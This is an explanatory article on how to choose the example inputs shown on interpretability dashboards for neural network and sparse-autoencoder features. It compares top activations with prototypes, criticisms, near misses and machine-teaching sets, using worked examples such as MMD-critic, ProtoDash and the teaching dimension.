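# Choosing examples to explain neural network features: prototypes, criticisms, near misses and teaching sets

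## Features, dashboards and explanation by example

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network do. The parts have no labels, so researchers usually run a large body of text or images through the network, collect the inputs to which one part responds most strongly, and compare them until a common theme appears. This method does not address which examples a person should see to form the right idea of a category. Researchers in explainable AI, cognitive psychology and machine teaching have long studied that question, and they rarely recommend the most extreme examples.

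### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

The simplest part to study is a unit, which is a single neuron or channel. For each input, it produces one number, its activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a unit has a separate activation for every token.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to faces of cats and fronts of cars.

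The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more properties than it has dimensions to keep them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand. Take two properties, each either present (1) or absent (0), and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the input has property f₁; if h is −1, it has f₂. The code fails only when both occur together, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither occurs. If each property turns up independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², which is tiny for rare properties. (A list of the inputs with the highest h would, incidentally, show only f₁.)

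A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that even when two properties lie along perpendicular directions, every neuron will respond to both if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The training objective can also favour neurons that respond to more than one property. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's loss is lower if the neuron fires for two properties (about 0.7) than if it fires for one (about 0.8).

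For these reasons much recent work looks at directions instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, that is, a weighted combination of many units, and its strength on an input is a number like any unit's activation. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Write x for the model's internal activity at one token. The SAE computes the activation of feature i as

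f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where w_i and b_i are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt x and, at the same time, the total amount of feature activation. The penalty on activation is what pushes most features to zero on any given token.

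Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activity accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original. The team read through random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons and found the features noticeably easier to interpret. However, an SAE feature can still be polysemantic.

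### One dashboard entry

A feature dashboard is a page that displays one unit or feature, mainly through inputs that activate it. The best-known example is probably Templeton and colleagues' dashboard for their Golden Gate Bridge feature. It shows short snippets, cut off mid-sentence at both ends, from the 20 inputs that activate the feature most. The colour behind each token shows its activation, from white for none to orange for the strongest. One snippet reads "across the country in San Francisco, the Golden Gate bridge was protected"; in another, someone hopes to see the bridge before sunset. Most readers will be able to name the feature after three or four snippets. According to *SAE Features*, a help page on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such dashboards, they also include statistics, the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, correlated neurons, and a way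 to test the feature on one's own text.

Templeton and colleagues show the top examples because they interpret these as the most extreme instances of the feature. Since each feature is inactive on nearly all text, they treat inactivity as the default and activity as the thing to understand. They also collected random examples from bands of activation spaced evenly between zero and the maximum.

The bands matter because a feature's weak activations can look quite different from its strong ones. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Bricken and colleagues could measure this change for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because a program can recognise the script without human judgement. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their data and 81% of the tokens on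 which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one reader's notes on the Claude work, warns that naming a feature after its top examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that very weak activations probably mean little and that the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This argument is strong for a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation, but Bricken and colleagues concede that it is not conclusive for larger models. Which inputs a dashboard should represent depends in part on how much weak activations matter, which remains unsettled.

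There is also no correct answer to check an explanation against. A labelled dataset records whether a photograph shows a dog, but nobody knows in advance what a feature represents. On Neuronpedia, one feature of Google's Gemma 2 27B model has three labels written by different language models. According to one, the feature fires on the token "Gibbs". According to another, it responds to a doubled percent sign in code or formatting. The third is a list: Gibbs free energy, bioaccumulation kinetics, Sweet Sixteen, customer reviews. The feature may be polysemantic, or two of the labels may be wrong. One can check whether a label lets someone predict the feature's activation on new text, which is about as close to correctness as a label can get.

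### Four families of example-based explanation

Explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models' decisions understandable, used examples as explanations long before SAEs existed. Its methods were designed to explain other things, so each needs some adjustment before it can explain a feature.

*Prototypes and criticisms* began as a way to summarise a dataset. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) define prototypes as data instances that represent the dataset, and criticisms as instances that the prototypes represent badly. A collection of dog photographs might have a few ordinary dogs as prototypes and a dog in a raincoat as a criticism. Most methods for choosing them don't use a model. One, for example, compares sets of examples using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for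 Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) use "prototype" slightly differently, for an example that characterises one class of a model's predictions. For a feature, the collection to summarise is the set of inputs that activate it, and someone has to choose how strong an activation must be to count. For the Arabic feature, a cutoff just above zero and a cutoff at 5 give very different collections.

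*Counterfactual and contrasting examples* explain a single decision. A counterfactual is the closest input to the original for which the model's prediction differs. For an applicant refused a loan, it is the most similar applicant who got one. Poché and colleagues pair it with the semi-factual, the farthest input for which the prediction stays the same. They favour real examples over generated ones because real examples are plausible by construction, but they relay a warning that good real counterfactuals are hard to find, since even a large dataset has few examples near most of its points. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) recounts that Patrick Winston, in early work on concept learning, used a related idea called near misses, which are examples that fall outside a class because they lack some minimal set of properties. Winston's program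 learned what an arch is from structures made of blocks, and one near miss had the right blocks with the two uprights pushed together. A feature makes no yes-or-no decision, so "the prediction differs" has to become "the activation drops below some level", and the level is again a choice.

*Influential training examples* explain how a trained model came to behave as it does. They are the training examples whose removal or reweighting would most change a chosen behaviour. Retraining the model without each example in turn would find them, but it would take too much computation. Influence functions are one way to estimate the effects instead. The chosen behaviour is usually the model's error on some test input. A feature has no correct output to measure error against, so the researcher must choose another quantity, such as the feature's activation on a given text. An SAE feature also depends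 on two training runs, the model's and the SAE's.

*Teaching sets* come from machine teaching, the study of which examples a teacher who knows a concept should show to a given learner. The aim is to convey a rule, often with as few examples as possible, and the best set depends on how the learner generalises. The mismatch with features is greatest here, because whoever builds a dashboard can measure the feature's activation on any text but can't state the rule.

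### Criticisms and near misses

Criticisms and near misses are both unusual examples in some sense, so they are easy to confuse. A criticism activates the feature but is atypical of the inputs that do, whereas a near miss resembles those inputs but does not activate the feature.

| Text | Activation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The 8:15 to Leeds is running forty minutes late. | 9.1 | typical |
| Our flight was delayed again, two hours this time. | 8.6 | typical |
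| The swallows came back three weeks late this spring. | 4.3 | criticism |
| The book was due in March and it is now June. | 3.9 | criticism |
| The 8:15 to Leeds is running on time. | 0 | near miss |
| The late Mr Harris drove the 8:15 to Leeds. | 0 | near miss |

A reader who sees only the typical rows will probably label the feature "transport delays". The swallows and the library book show that this label is too narrow, because the feature seems to respond to anything that happens after it was due. The near misses show what the feature doesn't respond to. The punctual train rules out "timetables", and the snippet about Mr Harris rules out "the word *late*". Twenty more snippets about delayed trains would not have ruled out any of these guesses.

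Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program, and on the same typo in C and Scheme. It did not fire when they put the misspelling into an English sentence giving walking directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid function arguments, so "typos in code" was too narrow, and they settled on "errors in code" as the description.

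In practice a program has to find near misses, so it needs a measure of similarity. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) study units in image models. For each of a unit's top examples, they search the dataset for the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average, using a separate, pretrained network to judge similarity. Their example is a neuron that responds to cartons but is labeled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. A near miss showing a cat without a carton would correct the label.

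Whether an example is a criticism depends on which prototypes accompany it. The swallows, for example, would no longer be a criticism if the set included a prototype about migrating birds. Whether a weakly activating example is a criticism or a near miss depends on the activation cutoff. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is faintly active on a snippet about another San Francisco landmark, so that snippet is a criticism under a cutoff near zero and a near miss under a higher one.

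### How people form categories from examples

Readers need different kinds of these examples depending on how they use them, and psychologists have two long-standing accounts of how people use examples. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s showed that people treat everyday categories as graded. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. Prototype theory explains such results by supposing that people keep a summary of a category's typical properties and compare new cases with it.

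Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people store individual cases instead. In their model, the probability that someone puts a new item in category A is the item's summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored items. Similarity multiplies across properties, so one bad mismatch lowers it sharply, and a close match to one stored case can count for more than a vague resemblance to several.

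If dashboard readers average the snippets they see, typical ones should serve them well and an odd one will shift the summary only a little. If they store individual cases instead, the one snippet about swallows should considerably affect their judgments. The exemplar formula also gives an awkward result when a page shows only activating inputs. Nothing is stored outside category A, so the two sums are equal and the formula assigns every new item to A with probability 1. Real readers can use their knowledge of ordinary text as the contrast, but ordinary text contains few sentences like the one about Mr Harris.

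People choose representative examples of a category rather than extreme ones. In *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026), participants chose small sets of examples from a continuum of morphed images. Rules that selected representative examples, with or without a bonus for diversity, matched their choices better than rules that maximised typicality or diversity alone. The diversity-only rule tended to select the two endpoints of the continuum, and a list of top examples is narrower still because it comes from one end. The experiment tested what people choose to show, which may differ from what helps somebody learn.

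## How prototypes, criticisms and diverse sets are computed

A program that chooses examples needs a measure of how similar two inputs are. The methods below use this measure to score a whole set of examples, so a second copy of something already chosen adds little to the score. The obvious simpler rule, which shows the inputs with the highest average similarity to the others, picks near copies because it scores each input separately. *What Makes a Good Example?* tried this rule on its morphed images, whose positions run from 0 to 1. With similarities from one of the two vision networks used, the three chosen examples were at positions 0.44, 0.5 and 0.55, all near copies of the midpoint.

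### Prototypes in MMD-critic

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, the best-known method for finding prototypes and criticisms together.

The method starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that returns the similarity of two inputs. A kernel is the inner product of two vectors, φ(x) and φ(y), that represent the inputs. These vectors can be enormous, but the method doesn't need to compute them, because it uses only the values of k. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.

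Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets through their average vectors. Take n activating inputs and a subset S containing m of them. The squared MMD is the squared distance between the average φ over all n inputs and the average φ over S. Multiplied out, it contains only kernel values:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term doesn't depend on S. Making MMD² small is therefore the same as making this score large:

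J(S) = (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In a talk on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the two parts relevancy and redundancy. Relevancy is high when the prototypes resemble many inputs, and redundancy is high when the prototypes resemble each other.

There are about 10²³ ways to pick 10 inputs from 1,000, which is too many to try, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. At each step it adds the input that raises J the most, until it has the required number.

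### Ten inputs and three slots

Suppose a polysemantic feature activates on ten inputs, six with sense A, three with sense B and one with sense C. If the kernel gives a similarity of 1 to inputs with the same sense and 0 to inputs with different senses, MMD² is the sum, over the three senses, of the squared difference between a sense's share of the inputs and its share of the prototypes.

Suppose also that the three top examples all have sense A. Their relevancy is 1.2 and their redundancy is 1, so they score 0.2. Greedy selection goes as follows, with each cell giving the score J after the addition:

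| Step | Add an A | Add a B | Add the C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 | A |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.33 | A |

At step 3, MMD-critic picks a second A over the only C, because two As and a B are closer to the true proportions of 6:3:1 than one of each would be. Its prototypes reflect how common each sense is, so a rare sense appears only when there are many prototypes or when the method selects criticisms.

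Greedy search comes with a well-known guarantee. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is zero for the empty set, never falls when an input joins (it is monotone), and shows diminishing returns (it is submodular), meaning that an input never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Szabó (2017), in another talk on *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, lists conditions on the kernel that are meant to secure this for J:

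- no similarity is negative;
- every input has the same positive similarity to itself;
- that self-similarity exceeds the sum of the input's similarities to all the others;
- no two different inputs have a similarity above the self-similarity divided by n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3.

For ten inputs, the last divisor is 1,177. The simplified kernel above is far from meeting the condition, since two different inputs of sense A have a similarity of 1. The score is also not monotone here, because adding a fourth prototype of any sense lowers it from 0.444 to 0.425 or less. Greedy search still happened to find the best set of three.

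A Gaussian kernel meets the four conditions if γ is large enough, but then every input resembles almost nothing except itself. In the limit, every set of m prototypes scores exactly 2/n − 1/m, whichever inputs it contains. A single prototype scores below the empty set's score of zero, so even in this limit, adding prototypes raises the score only after the first. The conditions therefore hold when the choice of prototypes hardly matters. With a kernel that groups inputs usefully, greedy search is only a sensible heuristic.

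### Criticisms and the witness function

To find what the prototypes miss, MMD-critic computes a witness function at each input:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ_{j∈S} k(x, xⱼ)

The witness function is positive where the prototypes are too sparse for the data and negative where they are too dense. With prototypes A, B and A, it is −0.07 for sense A, −0.03 for sense B and 0.1 for sense C. C has the largest absolute value, so it becomes the criticism.

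To choose several criticisms, the method picks the set C that maximises Σ|f(x)| + log det K_C, where K_C is the table of similarities among the criticisms. With self-similarities of 1, the determinant is 1 when the criticisms have nothing in common and 0 when two are identical, which sends its logarithm to minus infinity. The second term therefore keeps the criticisms different from each other, but it can also outweigh the first. Two criticisms with a similarity of 0.5 lower the score by 0.29, nearly three times the witness value that got C selected. Jitkrittum asks what would happen without the second term.

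Using the absolute value is a problem when criticisms are added to a page that keeps the top examples. With three As displayed, the witness is −0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The rule would add a fourth A because A has the largest absolute value, even though the negative sign means the page already shows too many As. A dashboard would have to use only the positive values, so that it adds B first and then C.

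One of the NIPS reviews of Kim and colleagues' paper (2016) objected that the criticism step looks like outlier detection, and that the experiments didn't compare it with an outlier detector. The experiments do lack that comparison, which Kim and colleagues list as future work, but the likeness to outlier detection is only partly right. The witness function gives higher values to neglected groups than to isolated oddities. Among 1,000 activating inputs, an input that resembles no other has a witness value of 0.001, while a neglected sense with 50 inputs has one of 0.05. The results on photographs of dog breeds fit this, since the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which are unusual but not rare.

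There is little better evidence on quality. On handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues classified new images by their nearest prototype and got error rates comparable to or lower than those of older methods, with the largest advantage for the first few prototypes. This tested only the prototypes, though a small pilot study with people tested both prototypes and criticisms. In *MARGIN*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) tested criticisms by training a classifier only on them. Their method links each input to its nearest neighbours, measures how much MMD changes when an input joins the data outside its own neighbourhood, and treats inputs where this quantity jumps as criticisms. Classifiers trained on their criticisms made more errors than classifiers trained on MMD-critic's. They count this in their method's favour, since criticisms should be poor guides to the typical case. But mislabelled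 or garbled inputs, which would teach a reader nothing, would also make bad training data.

### What the other methods reward

Other selection methods give different answers on the same ten inputs.

| Method | What it rewards | Best two | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | strong activation | A, A | A, A, A |
| MMD-critic | matching the proportions | A, B | A, A, B |
| ProtoDash | matching the proportions, using weights | A (0.6), B (0.3) | A (0.6), B (0.3), C (0.1) |
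| k-medoids and facility location | a close representative for every input | A, B | A, B, C |
| Set cover | covering this class while avoiding others | A, B | A, B, C |
| Determinantal point process | difference among the chosen | any two senses | A, B, C |

*k-medoids* is a clustering method that chooses real data points as cluster centres, minimising the total distance from each input to its nearest centre. *Facility location* scores a chosen set S by adding up each input's similarity to the closest example in the set: Σᵢ max_{j∈S} sim(i, j). The survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes the resemblance between the two, and they have the same optimum if distance is defined as 1 minus similarity. On the ten inputs, the facility location score rises from 6 to 9 to 10 as A, B and C are added. The score is monotone and submodular for any non-negative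 similarity, so the 63% guarantee holds without the strict conditions that MMD-critic needs. However, it requires the similarity of every pair of inputs. Schreiber, Bilmes and Noble (2019), who implemented the method in the Python package *apricot*, warn that its memory use grows with the square of the number of examples. A pool of 500 inputs per feature would be manageable, though perhaps not for the 34 million features of a large SAE.

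*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) generalises MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. It minimises the MMD between the data and the weighted prototypes. At each step it picks the input with the largest value of μⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), where μⱼ is the input's average similarity to the data and the sum runs over the prototypes chosen so far. Then it recomputes all the weights. In the example, these values start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three senses. Once an A has a weight of 0.6, the value for every other A drops to zero, so the next picks are B and C. The final weights equal the true shares and the MMD is zero. MMD-critic could only show that A is common by including it twice, whereas ProtoDash includes it once, with a weight that a dashboard could print beside the snippet.

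Gurumoorthy and colleagues' method has a weaker guarantee because adding weights makes the score only approximately submodular, but it accepts any symmetric positive definite kernel. They define criticisms as the examples farthest from the prototypes or with the lowest weights, so C in this example would be both the last prototype and the first criticism. Their method can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. A feature dashboard could then draw its snippets from clean, readable text while matching them to the activating inputs of the whole training corpus.

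*Set cover*, as proposed by Bien and Tibshirani (2011) in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype. It then chooses prototypes to minimise the number of inputs of the class that no chosen ball covers, plus the number of times a chosen ball covers an input of another class, plus a small penalty for each prototype. This is the only method in the table that uses inputs outside the class, which for a feature means inputs that do not activate it. Among handwritten sevens, it picks some with a serif and some without, but avoids any that look like a one. On a dashboard it would avoid an activating snippet surrounded by near misses, such as the sentence about the late train to Leeds. The resulting prototypes would be clear examples but wouldn't show the feature's boundary, so the near misses would have to appear separately.

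Set cover also determines how many prototypes to show. Bien and Tibshirani's method chose many more handwritten zeros than ones from about equal numbers of each, because people write zeros in more ways. At a fixed radius, the number of prototypes would roughly measure how varied a feature's inputs are.

A *determinantal point process* assigns each subset a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity table, the same quantity MMD-critic uses to keep its criticisms different from each other. It is the only method here that doesn't account for how many inputs an example represents. With two slots, A and C are as probable as A and B, and in a messy corpus the method would fill some slots with junk. In practice, people add a quality score for each item. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza, 2012) applies the approach to summarising news, where the chosen sentences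 have to be relevant to the documents as well as different from each other.

### Weighting inputs by activation

All of these methods were built for data in which every item counts equally. When they are applied to a feature, whoever builds the dashboard has to decide whether examples that activate the feature strongly should count for more.

MMD-critic can weight each input by its share of the total activation instead of by 1/n. Suppose the A inputs activate the feature at 9, the B inputs at 6 and the C input at 2. Sense A's weight then rises from 60% to 73%, and C's falls from 10% to under 3%. Greedy selection still picks A, B and A, but C's witness value drops to 0.03, so C is no longer the criticism. B now has the largest absolute value, because one prototype in three is more than its share of the weight. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the weakly activating monuments and tourist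 attractions would likewise be less likely to be shown, which is a drawback only if weak activations matter.

Determinantal point processes can use activation as a quality score. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) multiplies the similarity of items i and j by their quality scores qᵢ and qⱼ, and adds a setting that trades quality against diversity. If q is the raw activation, the selection can still favour the top examples over more diverse ones. Suppose two near-duplicates have a similarity of 0.9 and both activate at the maximum of 9. Without the extra setting, they score higher than a pair made of one of them and a completely unrelated input if the unrelated input activates below about 3.9, or 44% of the maximum.

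The prototypes and criticisms on a page can be chosen with different weights. In the ten-input example, weighting inputs by activation to choose prototypes and equally to choose criticisms would put A, B and A first and still include C.

### Similarity in the text or in the model

The choice of similarity measure can change the examples as much as the choice of method. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, facility location chose two images from each continuum using the internal representations of two vision networks. With ResNet-50 it chose positions averaging 0.38 and 0.88, and with ViT-B/16 it chose 0.11 and 0.38. The images and the rule were identical. (The most popular choice among the human participants was the two endpoints.)

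One of Schreiber and colleagues' selection rules favours inputs with high values on many different properties. This works well when the properties are word counts in news articles, but with handwritten digits, where the properties are pixels, the rule favoured images with ink in unusual places, which was mostly noise. Top examples carry a similar risk, since an extreme value can come from an odd input as easily as from a clear one.

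The similarity between a feature's examples can be measured in two main ways. One uses text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that places passages with similar meanings close together. The other uses the activity of the model under study. Poché and colleagues cite the argument that distances between raw inputs reflect the data more than the model, which is why recent methods tend to compare inputs by their representations inside the network. They add that nobody has shown one approach to be best, and that a person may not see why two examples count as similar. For example, given two red, round objects, the person may notice the colour when the model responded to the shape.

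Text embeddings have a further problem with SAE features, which activate on single tokens. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature descriptions, uses snippets that extend up to 18 tokens on either side of the most active token. An embedding of the whole snippet will mostly reflect its topic. If a feature responds to a doubled percent sign, a snippet about cooking and one about banking will have dissimilar embeddings and take up two slots, although the feature responds to the same thing in both.

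The model's activity at the most active token is closer than a text embedding to what the feature is computed from. But the feature is a direction in that activity, so any two inputs that activate it strongly will look alike for that reason alone. Subtracting the component along the feature's direction before comparing them would leave the differences that matter. The model may also group together cases that a reader needs to see separately. If late trains and late swallows look the same inside the network, one prototype will cover both, and the reader will again take the feature to mean "transport delays". I expect the model's activity to be better at exposing a polysemantic feature and a text embedding to be better at showing how general a single meaning is, but this is a guess based on how the measures work.

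### Uses on neural networks so far

The nearest published use is in image models. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) splits the activity of one layer of an image classifier into 32 concepts, using a small neural network trained to compress and rebuild that activity. For each concept, MMD-critic chooses prototypes from the training images, and the paper shows five of them with the relevant regions highlighted. The paper evaluates the system by how accurately and consistently the rebuilt activity reproduces the classifier's predictions. In one example, a classifier recognising an Australian kelpie, the score is about 99%. This score doesn't depend on which images are shown, so it is no evidence that MMD-critic's choices explain a concept better than the most strongly activating images would.

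No work published up to October 2026 appears to choose the displayed examples for SAE features with MMD-critic, ProtoDash, facility location or a determinantal point process. Recent papers still start from the strongest activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatically generated feature descriptions, extracts the 10 highest-activating sentences for each feature. *SAEVerbalizer* ranks examples by maximum activation and keeps up to 12 after removing duplicates. It counts two snippets as duplicates only if they are identical apart from capitals and spacing, so two reports about different delayed trains would both stay.

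Researchers have also used these tools in reverse, choosing training data by its SAE features. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) greedily picks training examples that together activate as many features as possible. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) scores images by the SAE units they activate. *IRDS* (2026) selects data for reinforcement learning by maximising a log-determinant over SAE features, a score that does satisfy the conditions for the 63% guarantee. To save time, it keeps a queue of 1,024 promising candidates instead of checking every one, and the result stays within 0.1% of the full greedy search. A similar shortcut would help when choosing examples for a feature with many thousands of activating inputs.

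## Machine teaching: choosing examples that convey a boundary

Even a good summary of the inputs that activate a feature can leave the reader unsure where the feature stops activating. Machine teaching addresses this more directly, because the teacher chooses examples for their effect on the learner. An example is worth showing if it rules out a wrong belief the learner might otherwise hold, even if it represents few other inputs.

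Suppose every text has a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and a feature fires when the score reaches a threshold of 63. The reader can see the scores but knows only that the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100. The three top examples, which score 98, 99 and 100, rule out only thresholds of 99 and 100, leaving 98 possibilities. An inactive text that scores 62 and an active text that scores 63 rule out every threshold except 63.

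*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar threshold, between 0 and 1, to compare teaching with other ways of learning. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a learner who receives random labelled examples needs about 1,000 of them. A learner who chooses which points to ask about needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher needs only two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above, even for much greater precision.

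Summarising methods like MMD-critic would not choose the pair 62 and 63. They select only from activating inputs, which exclude 62, and near copies add little to their scores, whereas this pair is informative because the two texts are so alike. People also seem to group similar examples when they teach. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), participants taught regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of text and not others, using clusters of similar strings. This clustering can make the patterns much easier to learn.

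### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how many examples a teacher needs. They start from a concept class, the set of all concepts the learner considers possible. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled examples that is consistent with that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept needs the most examples:

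TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

Teaching any threshold from 1 to 100 takes at most two examples, and thresholds of 1 and 100 need only one each. The examples must lead any consistent learner to the right concept, which rules out private codes. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree that showing a text with a score of 63 means "the threshold is 63", and one example would always be enough.

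The number of examples needed depends on which firing rules the reader thinks are possible. If the reader thinks the feature might also stop firing above some upper score, the teacher needs up to four examples: the lowest and highest active scores, and the inactive score just outside each. If the reader thinks the feature might fire on any set of scores, the teacher has to show all 101.

Goldman and Kearns's result for conjunctions is closer to real features. A conjunction is a concept that requires several yes-or-no properties at once. If r of the properties matter and at least one doesn't, the teacher needs r + 2 examples. Take a simplified version of Templeton and colleagues' feature for errors in code, and suppose the reader considers four properties:

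| Text | Code | Error | Long | Mentions a date | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | active |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | active |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | inactive |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | inactive |

Texts 1 and 2 differ in everything irrelevant, so they show that length and dates don't matter. Text 3 shows that the feature requires code, and text 4 shows that it requires an error. Without texts 3 and 4, the reader couldn't rule out "code", "errors" or even "any text" as explanations. Adding more active examples, however varied, wouldn't rule them out either.

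A dashboard could also include a note that length and dates are irrelevant, which would make text 2 unnecessary. *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2023) studies machine teaching with and without this kind of information.

A polysemantic feature is roughly several conjunctions joined by "or". Goldman and Kearns teach each conjunction separately, so the number of examples grows with the number of meanings. Their proof holds only if the learner knows how many meanings there are, because the teacher can force the learner to add another meaning but can't set an upper limit. A dashboard with three kinds of snippet therefore shows that a feature has at least three meanings but can't rule out more.

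Some simple concepts are very hard to teach through examples. Suppose the reader thinks that a feature fires either on every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or on all but one. If there is no exception, the teacher can prove this only by showing every mention.

Finding the shortest teaching sequence is a set cover problem. Each example covers the wrong concepts that it rules out, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together cover all of them. In Bien and Tibshirani's set cover method, described earlier, prototypes cover inputs instead. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A greedy search, which always adds the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts, finds a sequence whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

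### Teaching as the inverse of learning

The teaching dimension assumes a learner who drops a concept after one contradiction and has no preference among those that remain. Zhu and colleagues allow any learner. Learning goes from a set of examples D to a model θ̂. Teaching goes the other way, from a target model to a set of examples that would produce it:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learner(D)

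The risk measures how far the learner ends up from the target. The cost can be the number of examples or the effort of reading them, and η sets how much the cost matters. A dashboard with room for 20 snippets fixes the number of examples instead, so its designer would choose the set of 20 with the lowest risk.

To choose examples, the teacher has to work out what the learner would conclude from each candidate set. Zhu and colleagues show why the details of the learner matter with a program that learns the slope of a line through the origin. Ordinary least squares learns the slope from any single point on the line. Ridge regression pulls its estimates towards zero, so the teacher has to show it a point above the line. If the true slope is 1 and the ridge penalty is 1, the teacher can show the point (1, 2), and the learner gets 2/(1 + 1) = 1. From the same point, a learner with a penalty of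 2 would get 2/3, and ordinary least squares would get 2.

### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching extends this to learners who believe things with different degrees of confidence. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

where the sum runs over all the example sets the teacher could show. If P(x) is the same for every set, the teacher chooses a set with a probability proportional to the probability that the learner infers the target from it.

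The rule has four components. The target inference, Θ, is what the reader should come to believe, such as "the threshold is 63". The explanation, x, is what the reader sees, here a set of texts marked active or inactive, and P(x) can give more weight to sets that are short or easy to read. The learner model, P_L, gives the reader's beliefs after seeing x. The teacher model, P_T, is the selection rule, and a dashboard could sample from it or take the most probable set.

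Suppose the reader starts with equal belief in all 100 thresholds, and the teacher can choose between three sets:

| Example set | Thresholds left | Learner's belief in 63 | Teacher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 99 and 100 active | 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 inactive, 75 active | 25 | 4% | 4% |
| 62 inactive, 63 active | 1 | 100% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method assumes a model of the learner, even if nobody has written it down. In MMD-critic, the target is the data distribution, and the implied learner reconstructs it from the prototypes. For a list of top examples, the implied learner would have to infer the whole feature from its extremes.

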